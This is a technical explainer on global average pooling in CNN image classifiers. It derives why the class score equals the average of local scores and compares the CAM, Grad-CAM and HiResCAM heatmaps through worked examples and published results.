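# Global average pooling, shift invariance and reading a CNN's class score as a sum of local contributions

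## From image to class scores, and the argument to be tested

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A CNN image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and computes a number, the class score, for each class on a fixed list ("hen", "barbell", "garden spider"). It predicts the class with the highest score. CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, dates the takeover by transformers, a rival design, to 2021. CNNs are still common, for instance in medical imaging.

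In many CNN classifiers, the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of features, global average pooling (GAP) averages the grid over all its positions, and a single linear layer turns those averages into class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, describes this ending as widespread in modern classifiers, including some transformers. Averaging and the linear layer are about the simplest operations in the network, and some researchers infer from this that people can read such a classifier much like a linear model, with every part of the image adding its own share to the score. How far that inference holds depends on what the network does before the average as well as after it.

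### From pixels to a grid of features

A computer represents a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels as a block of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer processes such a block with a set of filters, each a small block of numbers called weights. In an example from Li and colleagues, the image measures 32×32×3 and the filter 5×5×3. At one position, the layer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a single number, which tends to be high where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. The layer then slides the filter across the image and repeats the calculation at each position. The filter fits at 28×28 positions, so it produces a 28×28 map.

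Six filters yield six maps. For what follows, it is more useful to view them as a 28×28 grid with a list (a vector) of six numbers at every point. Each entry in the vector is a channel. After the convolution, the network usually sets all negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

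A convolutional layer uses the same filter weights at every position, so it needs few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ten 5×5 filters on a colour image need 760 parameters, whatever the image's size.

Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's grid. A number in the first layer depends on a 5×5 patch of pixels. A number in the second depends on a patch of first-layer numbers, each with its own patch of pixels. The set of input pixels that can affect a given position is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. With filters K pixels wide, moving one step at a time, L layers give a receptive field 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide, which is 7 pixels for three layers of 3×3 filters and 21 for ten. This growth is slow compared with the size of a large photograph, so networks also shrink the grid along the way, for example by moving a filter two steps at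 a time (a stride of two). One step on the smaller grid covers more of the original image, so each further layer widens the receptive field by more.

The running example is ResNet-50, one of a family of very deep CNNs that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It takes a 224×224 image. Its layers halve the width and height of the grid five times, to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, while the number of channels rises to 2,048. The last convolutional layer outputs the feature grid, which is 7×7×2048, with a vector of 2,048 numbers at each of its 49 positions, or cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels when the 7×7 grid is laid over the image. The square shows only the cell's place in the layout, and the cell's receptive field is larger.

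It is hard to say exactly what the channels respond to. First-layer filters often pick up edges and colour contrasts. According to Li and colleagues, filters in deeper layers are harder to visualise and tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters.

### Two ways to end the network

The classifier converts the 100,352 numbers in the feature grid into class scores, for example 1,000 of them. It uses a linear layer, which has a separate weight for each input number and class. To compute a class's score, the layer multiplies each input by its weight for that class, sums the products and adds a constant for the class. If the classifier is a single linear layer, that layer is called the linear head. A class score, also called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of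 each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "hen" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The older way to connect the grid to the scores is to flatten the grid into one long row of numbers and feed the row into a fully connected layer, where every output has a separate weight for every input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network of this kind trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet flattens its final 6×6×256 grid to 9,216 numbers and passes them through two layers of 4,096 units each, then to the 1,000 class scores (Ontario Tech University, *Early Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2026).

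Flattening leads to a large number of weights in the next layer: the step from 9,216 numbers to 4,096 units takes 37.7 million. *Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017) puts 54,534,144 of AlexNet's 62,378,344 parameters, or 87%, in the two hidden fully connected layers. The final layer brings the share to 94%. This agrees with the rule of thumb that Krizhevsky gave in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014), that the fully connected layers of CNNs of that period held about 95% of the parameters and did only 5 to 10% of the computation. VGG16, a deeper network from 2014, also has most of its parameters in these layers. Its first fully connected layer has 102,760,448 weights, out of about 138 million parameters in total, according to the layer-by-layer count in *CNN Architectures* (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2018).

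Global average pooling does away with most of this. For each channel it takes the mean over all cells, so the 7×7×2048 grid becomes a single vector of 2,048 means, and the linear head works on those. If m₁ is the mean of the first channel, m₂ the mean of the second and so on, the score of one class is

score = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈m₂₀₄₈

where the w's are that class's weights and b is its constant.

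For 1,000 classes, then, the pooled head has 2,048 × 1,000 = 2,048,000 weights. A linear layer on the flattened grid would have 100,352 × 1,000 = 100,352,000, which is 49 times as many and well over the size of all of AlexNet. (Either way there are another 1,000 constants, one per class.)

The extra weights in the flattened version let the class score depend on where each feature appears. Suppose one channel responds to dogs' ears. After flattening, the class "dog" has 49 weights for that channel, one for each cell of the grid. Training could make these weights large in the upper half of the picture, where ears usually are, and small at the bottom. After pooling, "dog" has a single weight for the channel, which applies to ears anywhere in the picture. AlexNet can also respond to combinations of features at particular places, because its two hidden layers include nonlinear steps.

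### Why Lin, Chen and Yan introduced the average

*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced the idea of ending a classifier with a global average. Most of the paper is about replacing each plain filter with a tiny neural network that slides over the image in the same way, but these stronger local layers also made a simpler ending possible. Lin and colleagues had the last layer produce one map per class, averaged each map, and sent the averages straight to softmax. Their original version of GAP therefore had no linear head, and the average of the "cat" map was the score for "cat".

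"Network in Network" criticized fully connected layers mainly for overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training images and then does worse on new ones. To limit this, AlexNet had needed dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step. Global average pooling has no parameters to adjust, so it cannot itself overfit.

To test this, Lin and colleagues trained one network with different final layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With a fully connected layer, the network got 11.59% of the test images wrong. Adding dropout reduced the error to 10.88%, and using global average pooling (GAP) instead reduced it to 10.41%. GAP's advantage over dropout is slight, since it amounts to 47 of the 10,000 test images and the paper gives one figure per model with no spread over repeated runs. On a more conventional CNN, the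 error was 17.56% with the fully connected layer, 15.99% with dropout and 16.46% with GAP, so GAP again beat the plain fully connected layer but did worse than dropout. Lin and colleagues suggested that ordinary filters may be too weak for GAP, which requires each final map to detect a whole class.

They also expected pooling to make the classifier more robust to translation, meaning shifts of the object within the frame. For example, if a channel has the value 4.9 in one cell of the 7×7 grid and zero in the other 48, its mean is 0.1, and it stays 0.1 if the response moves to any other cell. In a flattened network, the same move multiplies the response by a different weight, which training may have set to a quite different value. The paper gives only an argument for this robustness and does not report how the scores change when an image shifts.

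Lin and colleagues also argued that having one map per class makes the network easier to interpret. They wrote that fully connected layers "act as a black box in between" the convolutional layers and the classes, whereas people can read each class's map as a confidence map, showing how strongly the network responds to that class at each place. They displayed the ten maps for CIFAR-10 test images they had chosen, with only the top 10% of responses visible. In these examples, the strongest responses in the correct class's map fell roughly where the object was, although the training labels had contained no information about location.

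Later networks kept the average but put a linear head after it. GoogLeNet did so in 2014, with 1,024 channels and 1,000 classes, and ResNet followed, with 2,048 channels in its larger versions. Because all the classes in such a network draw on the same channels, no single channel is the "cat" map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed how to recover a map for each class. Its method, class activation mapping, multiplies each channel's map by the weight that the head gives that channel for the class, then adds up the results. The values of the resulting map over the grid account for the class score.

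### The argument in five premises

A linear model computes its output as a weighted sum of its inputs. For example, a model of monthly rents might add 15 euros per square metre, 200 for a balcony and a fixed 300. It would predict a rent of 900 + 200 + 300 = 1,400 euros for a 60-square-metre flat with a balcony. We can read the balcony's contribution directly from this sum, and it is the same 200 euros in every flat, whatever its size.

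The comparison with CNNs puts regions of the image where the rent model has floor area and balconies. It relies on the local score, the class score one gets by applying the linear head to a single cell instead of to the pooled vector. The 49 local scores for one class, laid out on the grid, form that class's evidence map. If the "dog" map has 9.8 in some cell, that cell adds 9.8/49 = 0.2 to the score for "dog", and the temptation is to credit the 0.2 to whatever is visible at that spot in the photograph. Spelled out, the argument runs:

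1. Every cell has equal weight, because the average counts each of them once.
2. The head is linear, so the class score is the average of the local scores.
3. Each local score describes the image region at that cell.
4. The class score is therefore a sum of independent regional contributions, as in a linear model.
5. Linear models are interpretable.

Conclusion: the classifier's decision is interpretable.

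Karjauv states the first two premises as an equation. The third is close to how Zhou and colleagues justify their maps. They expect each channel to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, and conclude that a map's value at a position "directly indicates the importance" of the activation there for the class. For the last premise, one can cite *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), which calls linear models "a canonical example of an intrinsically interpretable model" but notes that in practice people tend to make the claim only for models with few non-zero weights.

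Djoumessi and Berens (2026) draw the analogy in *SoftCAM*, a medical imaging paper. They write that the scores in an evidence map are all "weighted equally" in computing the class probabilities, so patches with high values contribute more to the prediction, "analogous to linear models". They make this comparison for their own network, which applies the class weights at every cell before averaging, and they consider the ordinary GAP classifier a black box. But none of the five premises is specific to their network, so if the argument is sound, it also applies to the ordinary GAP classifier.

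## Why the class score equals an average of local scores

The premise that the class score is the average of the local scores is the easiest of the five to settle because it follows from algebra. It holds for every image and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training.

### The derivation

Number the cells of the feature grid from 1 to n (n = 49 for ResNet-50) and call their vectors h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. For a given class, the linear head has a vector of weights w and a constant b. The notation w·h stands for the weighted sum of the entries of h. The local score at cell i is then

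sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

The network itself never computes these local scores. It averages the vectors first and applies the head once:

score = w·[(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n] + b

Weighted sums have two convenient properties. Adding two vectors and then taking the weighted sum gives the same result as taking the two weighted sums and adding them: w·(g + h) = w·g + w·h. And dividing a vector by n divides its weighted sum by n. Together they allow w to move inside the brackets:

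score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b

The constant is still outside. But the average of n copies of b is just b, so every cell can have its own copy:

score = [(w·h₁ + b) + (w·h₂ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]/n = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

Averaging and a linear head can therefore be applied in either order with the same result. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) derive the same identity in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* and note that a linear head applied at every cell is a convolutional layer with 1×1 filters. A programmer can therefore get the local scores of a trained ResNet-50 without retraining by applying the head before averaging, although the head then requires 49 times as much computation.

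Djoumessi and Berens distinguish the ordinary GAP classifier from their own network, which applies the class weights before averaging. Given the same features and weights, the two orders produce identical class scores and evidence maps. If one network is easier to interpret than the other, the reason has to be something other than the order, such as how each was trained.

### A grid with four cells

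In this example, the feature grid has 2×2 cells and two channels. The class "dog" has weights (1, −1), the class "cat" has weights (−0.5, 1), and neither has a constant term.

| Cell | Feature vector | Local "dog" score | Local "cat" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| Top right | (2, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Mean of the column | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |

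The network itself computes the class scores from the pooled vector (2, 1). The "dog" score is 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, and the "cat" score is −0.5×2 + 1×1 = 0. Both equal the means of the local scores.

The local "dog" score at the top right is 0 because both channels are active there and their effects on "dog" cancel. The bottom left cell lowers the "dog" score, so the average combines evidence for and against the class.

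If "dog" also has a constant of 0.5, the local scores become 4.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 2.5. Their mean is 1.5, which equals the score computed from the pooled vector, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The constant needs more care if the network sums the cells instead of averaging them. The summed vector is (8, 4), so the "dog" score is 8 − 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, but the four local scores add up to 6 because each includes the constant, which should count only once. The totals match if each cell gets a quarter of the constant or if the constant is left out of the map and added separately. In their derivation of class activation mapping, Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum and avoid the problem by setting the constant to zero, on the grounds that it hardly affects accuracy.

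Apart from the constant, a sum and a mean differ only by a factor of n, which a network can offset with weights n times smaller. The factor matters when someone adds up the local scores of a network that was trained with averages, because this multiplies every class score by n. Doing so keeps the ranking of the classes but changes their probabilities. In the example without constants, the averaged scores of 1 and 0 give "dog" a probability of 0.73, and the summed scores of 4 and 0 give it 0.98.

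### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) plots the local scores from this identity without the constant, so the map's value at cell i is w·hᵢ. For "dog" in the example, the map has 4 and 0 in the top row and −2 and 2 in the bottom row. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a heatmap.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the hot areas coincide with objects, using the localization task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. A program gets five guesses per image, and at least one must name the right class and give a box that overlaps well with the box a person drew around the object. They removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which left a grid of 14×14 cells instead of 7×7, and added one convolutional layer, GAP and a linear head. They trained this network on class labels only. To get a box, they kept the part of the map above 20%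 of its maximum and drew a rectangle around the largest connected piece.

This network failed on 42.9% of the test images. A hand-made rule that proposed both tight and loose boxes reduced the error to 37.1%. Although the network was trained without boxes, this was within three points of AlexNet trained with boxes, which had an error of 34.2%. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had a much lower error of 26.7%.

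In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, CAM also localized objects about as well as six later methods. All were tested under a common protocol, with accuracy averaged over looser and stricter overlap thresholds. On ImageNet, CAM scored 62.4% on average over three networks, and the later methods scored between 61.1% and 63.1%.

The identity guarantees only that the local scores average to the class score, not that the high ones fall on the object. A network with random weights also satisfies it, but there is no reason to expect that network's dog scores to be higher where the dog is. Trained networks do tend to have high local scores on or near the object, but this is an empirical finding about training, and it was surprising in 2015.

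### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

CAM needs a network that ends in GAP and a linear head, because it takes its channel weights from that head. Networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16, have no such weights. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain VGG16 before they could apply CAM, and its classification error rose by two to three percentage points, depending on the baseline.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gets around this with gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to one number in the feature grid is the rate at which the score changes when that number increases slightly and all others stay fixed. Each channel has one gradient at every cell, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all cells to get the channel's weight. It then multiplies each channel's map by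 its weight, adds up the maps, and sets negative values to zero. On an unmodified VGG16, Grad-CAM localized objects about as well as CAM did on the rebuilt version. Its top-1 localization error was 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM, and its top-5 error was 46.4%, against 45.1%.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, objected to averaging the gradients. At each cell, their method, HiResCAM, instead multiplies every channel's value by the gradient at that cell and adds up the products.

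For a network that ends in GAP and one linear layer, all three methods produce the same map, so there is nothing to dispute. The class score depends on channel k only through wₖmₖ, the channel's weight times its mean over the n cells. Raising channel k by one unit at a single cell raises mₖ by 1/n and so changes the score by wₖ/n. The gradient is therefore wₖ/n at every cell and for every image.

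HiResCAM multiplies the features at cell i by these gradients and gets (w·hᵢ)/n. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients of channel k over the cells, but all n of them equal wₖ/n, so their average does too, and Grad-CAM also gets (w·hᵢ)/n at cell i. CAM gets w·hᵢ there. The three maps differ only by the factor n, which disappears when software rescales a map for display.

In the example, the gradients for "dog" at all four cells are 0.25 for the first channel and −0.25 for the second. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM (before it drops the negative values) both give 1, 0, −0.5 and 0.5. These are the CAM values divided by four, and they add up to the class score of 1.

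Selvaraju and colleagues had already proved the part of this result about CAM and Grad-CAM, though their main text equates the two sets of weights and only the appendix includes the constant factor. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats the derivation index by index, with the factor included. According to Draelos and Carin, the result covers ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, so for a large share of well-known CNNs, the choice between these heatmaps makes no difference if they are applied to the last convolutional layer.

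Matching the CAM also depends on using the gradient of the class score. Some researchers use the gradient of the softmax probability instead, including Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. With GAP and a linear head, this gradient is still the same at every cell, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still produce the same map. But the gradient now also depends on the weights of the competing classes, so that map is no longer the CAM of the class.

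### What goes wrong when the grid is flattened

If the network flattens the grid before a single linear layer, the gradient at a cell is the channel's separate weight for that cell. Here is a 2×2 grid with one channel and no constant:

| Cell | Feature | Weight | Contribution to the score (HiResCAM) | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
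| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 2 | 8 |

The class score is 2, the sum of the four products of feature and weight. HiResCAM reproduces these products. Grad-CAM replaces all four weights with their mean, which is 1, so it returns the feature map unchanged. The Grad-CAM map is highest at the top left, the one cell that lowers the score. It also assigns 2 to the bottom right cell, which cannot affect the score because its weight is zero.

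Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the general case with a table of gradients that has one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every row with the average row. This loses no information if the rows are equal, as they are under GAP with a linear head, and loses more as the rows differ more.

Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the true contributions on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of objects. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that flatten the grid, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce different maps. The average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM it was always 0 by definition, because HiResCAM computes the true contributions. These distances are hard to judge on their own, and the more informative result is that Grad-CAM's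 maps looked better. For most classes, crowd workers who compared the two more often called Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant).

Draelos and Carin conclude that an explanation should not be judged by how much it overlaps with the object. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. The same caution applies to CAM's localization results, which measure how well the maps locate objects and are only indirect evidence of what the network used.

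Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the zero-weight case in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a network similar to VGG16, with a final grid of 14×14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer, so the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet. Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted objects in those 54 rows of pixels. HiResCAM cannot highlight the cells in the nine masked rows of the grid, because the gradient there is zero.

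They also proved a result for a much simpler network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random, untrained weights. If the network has more than 20 filters and its head does not use the lower half of the grid, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the unused half. The proof covers only untrained networks, so the trained network is still needed as evidence that the problem persists after training.

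HiResCAM's guarantee holds only when a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin say that with several fully connected layers, neither method has been proven to highlight only relevant locations.

### Which changes break the identity

An exact split over cells exists whenever the class score has the form

score = b + v₁·h₁ + v₂·h₂ + … + vₙ·hₙ

where the weight vectors v₁ to vₙ are fixed before the image arrives. Under GAP with a linear head, they are all equal to w/n. In the flattened network with one linear layer, they differ from cell to cell, and the score is still an exact sum of one term per cell. So position-specific linear weights do not break the decomposition. They do change its meaning, since there is no longer one scoring rule for the whole grid, and the same features can count for a class in one corner and against it in another. A pooling step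 that gives central cells a larger fixed weight than those at the edge is harmless in the same way. So are several linear layers in a row, which amount to a single one as long as nothing nonlinear stands between them.

A nonlinear head breaks the identity between the class score and the average of local scores. Suppose a grid has two cells with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the first channel detects ears and the second detects muzzles. Let the head's score for "dog" be the smaller of the two channels, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. Each cell scores 0 on its own, but the pooled vector (1, 1) scores 1. That score comes from combining the two cells, and the network's arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide it between them. Karjauv likewise notes that one can still apply a nonlinear head at every cell, and that the results may be informative, but that they no longer average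 to the class score. If a continuous head satisfies the identity for every possible grid, it must be linear apart from a constant.

Nonlinear steps can be easy to overlook. For one set of experiments, Karjauv trained linear heads on feature vectors scaled to unit length. This scaling is nonlinear, so if it happens after pooling, the identity fails even though the head is linear. In the four-cell example, scaling the pooled vector (2, 1) to unit length gives a "dog" score of about 0.45. Scaling each cell's vector before pooling instead gives local scores of 1, 0, −1 and 1, which average 0.25.

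The identity can also fail because of the pooling step. If the network takes each channel's maximum instead of its mean, the pooled vector in the example is (4, 2), a combination that occurs in no cell. The "dog" score is then 2, while the local scores average 1. With attention pooling, the network computes each cell's weight from the image, so the class score is still a weighted average of local scores, but the weights can differ between images.

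### Linear in the features, not in the pixels

The comparison with the rent model is exact at the level of the feature grid. In the four-cell example, replacing the top left vector, (4, 0), with zeros changes the pooled vector to (1, 1) and lowers the "dog" score from 1 to 0. This drop is a quarter of that cell's local score of 4, and it would be the same whatever the other three cells contained.

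But nobody can make that change by editing the photograph, because painting over a patch of pixels alters every cell whose receptive field includes the patch, through dozens of nonlinear layers. The identity applies only to the feature vectors those layers output, and doesn't describe how the layers compute them from the pixels.

Different evidence maps can give the same class score. If a step inserted before the average moved every cell's vector to the diagonally opposite position, the average would not change, and neither would any class score for any image. But the evidence map would be rotated by 180 degrees, so a heatmap would highlight the wrong part of the photograph. If the step instead replaced every vector with the mean vector, the class scores would still be the same, but every local score would equal the class score and the map would be flat. The identity holds for all three maps,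 so it does not establish that a cell's vector describes the part of the image beneath it. That depends on the layers that produced the vector.

This limits what Draelos and Carin's proof shows. They describe a CNN with one fully connected layer as a feature extractor followed by a regression, call regression "fully interpretable", and promise a map of only the locations the model used. Their proof, however, concerns cells. To get from cells to the photograph, they rely on the remark that enlarging the map is acceptable because typical CNNs preserve spatial relationships. Karjauv is more cautious and treats the independence of the cells as a working assumption, which is not strictly true because their receptive fields overlap.

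A cell can depend on pixels far outside the square beneath it. In their masked network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off nine of the 14 rows of the grid, or 64% of its cells. If each cell depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, 64% of the image would have stopped affecting the classifier's output. Only 24% did, because the receptive fields of the five remaining rows extend far down into the rest of the image.

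## From local scores to probabilities and decisions

When people ask about a classifier's decision, they may mean the class score, the probability that softmax computes from all the class scores, or the winning class. Only the class score is an average of local scores. The four-cell example shows how the other two relate to it:

| Cell | Local "dog" score | Local "cat" score | "Dog" minus "cat" | Local "dog" probability |
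|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Bottom left | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.559 |

The last column comes from applying softmax to the two local scores in each cell. The network applies softmax only once, to the class scores of 1 and 0. This gives "dog" a probability of 0.73, so the network predicts "dog".

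### Why "dog" beat "cat"

"Dog" wins because its class score is higher than that of "cat". Both scores are averages over the same cells, so the difference between them is exactly the average of the "dog" minus "cat" map. The values in that map are 6, −1, −4 and 3, which average to 1, the margin by which "dog" wins.

The "dog" map alone doesn't show how each cell affects the probability of "dog". Its top-right value is 0, but replacing that cell's vector with zeros lowers the "cat" score from 0 to −0.25, which raises the probability of "dog" from 0.73 to 0.78.

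The gap also determines the odds of "dog" against "cat". Softmax divides by the same total for every class, so these odds are e raised to the power of the gap, here e¹ or about 2.7 to 1. Each cell contributes a quarter of its own gap. The top left contributes 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and the bottom left contributes −1, which multiplies them by about 0.37.

The probability has no such fixed shares. Replacing the top left vector with zeros reduces the gap from 1 to −0.5, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.38. If the other cells had favoured "dog" more strongly, making the total gap 6, the same replacement would reduce the gap to 4.5, and the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.989.

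The probability also differs from the average of the local probabilities, which is 0.56 instead of 0.73. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the top left cell, with a gap of 6, has only a slightly higher probability than the bottom right cell, with a gap of 3. The two ways of averaging can even lead to different predicted classes. With gaps of 6, −1, −1 and −1, the average gap of 0.75 gives "dog" a probability of 0.68, but the local "dog" probabilities average 0.45.

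In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) averaged the local probabilities of a trained ResNet-50 without retraining it. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0% on ImageNet and from 83.3% to 79.0% on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

### Adding the same amount to every class

Kim and colleagues object that a network's predictions do not determine its map for a single class. Adding 3 to every local score of both classes raises both class scores by 3. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e³, a factor that cancels, so no probability changes. Yet the whole "dog" map is now positive, including the cells that favour "cat".

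CAM leaves out the constants, so adding 3 to each class's constant would not change its maps. But Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that adding the same amount to a channel's weight for every class also shifts all class scores by the same amount, and this does change each class's map, most where that channel is active.

In the example, suppose we subtract 1 from the first channel's weight and add 3 to the second's, for both classes. The weights become (0, 2) for "dog" and (−1.5, 4) for "cat", and the class scores become 2 and 1. The probabilities stay the same for every image.

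| Cell | Original "dog" map | After adding 3 | After changing the weights | "Dog" minus "cat" in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Bottom left | −2 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

With the new weights, the "dog" map highlights exactly the two cells that favour "cat".

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built such a pair on a real network, using two linear heads that take the same features and make identical predictions. They explained the class scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back to the pixels. They tested these explanations on images tiled from photographs of different classes. The photograph of the right class received 65.7% of the positive contributions with one head and 11.9% with the other.

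Ordinary linear classifiers have the same problem. In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) plot six toy models with three classes and one input. All six make identical predictions, although every class's curve rises in one model and falls in another. The rent model avoids this only because it outputs a single number with no softmax after it. So the premise that linear models are interpretable needs qualifying when there are several classes.

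The best reply to Kim and colleagues is to use differences between class maps. Anything added equally to every class's map cancels when one map is subtracted from another, as the last column of the table shows. Setpal and Liu (2026) prove this in general in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. Using differences also addresses Kim and colleagues' complaint that nobody can say in words what a CAM value means, because a cell's raw, signed difference, divided by the number of cells, is its contribution to the logarithm of the odds between the two classes.

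Some classifiers do not have this ambiguity. If a network has one output and uses a sigmoid (the two-class form of softmax) to turn it into the probability of "disease", its score is the logarithm of the odds of disease. The same is true of each class score when a network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of many classes. Gairola and colleagues found that training linear heads in this way usually made explanations more specific to the class, but Grad-CAM on conventional networks, the case closest to CAM, did not improve consistently. Oh and Noh added a head of this kind to a ResNet-50 and used it only for the maps. CAM's top-1 localization accuracy on ImageNet rose from 47.7% to 49.4%, but Grad-CAM's fell from 41.1% to 40.3%.

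### What rescaling does to the map

The CAM that people see is usually a rescaled version of the raw map. According to Kim and colleagues, two ways of rescaling are common. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, which turns the "dog" map of 4, 0, −2 and 2 into 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The other subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, which gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.67.

Neither version sums or averages to the class score of 1 or the probability of 0.73. Kim and colleagues therefore say that CAM fails completeness, the requirement that the attributions sum to the model's output. They treat the probability as the output, so the raw map fails too.

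Both versions also put a zero at the bottom left, although replacing that cell's vector with zeros would raise the "dog" score from 1 to 1.5. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a cell marked zero counts against the class or has no effect.

Subtracting the minimum undoes the addition of 3, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't undo the change of weights, which alters each cell by a different amount.

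Differences between rescaled maps are also unreliable. Under the first method, the "cat" map of −2, 1, 2 and −1 becomes 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. Subtracting it from the rescaled "dog" map gives 1, −0.5, −1 and 0.5, which sums to zero, as if the two classes had tied. Subtracting the original maps before any rescaling avoids this problem.

### Difference maps with many classes

With 1,000 classes, "dog" has to beat 999 rivals, and each comparison has its own difference map. Setpal and Liu show that the full set determines the probability:

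p(dog) = 1 / [1 + e^−(gap to rival 1) + e^−(gap to rival 2) + …]

Reading 999 maps is impractical, so a method has to choose one rival or combine several. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compared these options in *DiffGradCAM*, using four networks trained on ImageNet, 5,000 images, and maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean of the rival scores barely changed the Grad-CAM map, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. Subtracting the strongest rival's score changed it much more. For ResNet-50, the mean squared difference was 0.086, or a typical difference of about 0.29 on the 0-to-1 scale.

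Training can explain why subtracting the mean across classes makes so little difference. Under the standard loss for softmax classifiers, each training image changes the weights of all the classes, and these changes add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never alters the average of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pushes this average towards zero. Once it is near zero, the maps of all the classes average to about zero at every cell, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Ordinary training therefore largely determines the single-class map, even though the predictions do not, and the extreme examples above require someone to alter the weights on purpose.

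Piland and colleagues recommend the mean because it reproduces Grad-CAM on normal networks. But the map against the strongest rival is the relevant one for explaining why the network chose one class over the runner-up, and its difference from Grad-CAM is not a flaw.

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare a class with those most similar to it. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in their wings. Grad-CAM highlights the body for both species, while Finer-CAM's difference map highlights the wings. On CUB, they blacked out the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much more confidence the network lost in the right species than in the most similar one. This extra loss was 0.112 for Finer-CAM and 0.101 for Grad-CAM, a modest gain. By default, Finer-CAM subtracts only 60% of the similar class's score, so its map does not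 add up to the difference between the two scores, and 40% of any amount shared by both classes remains.

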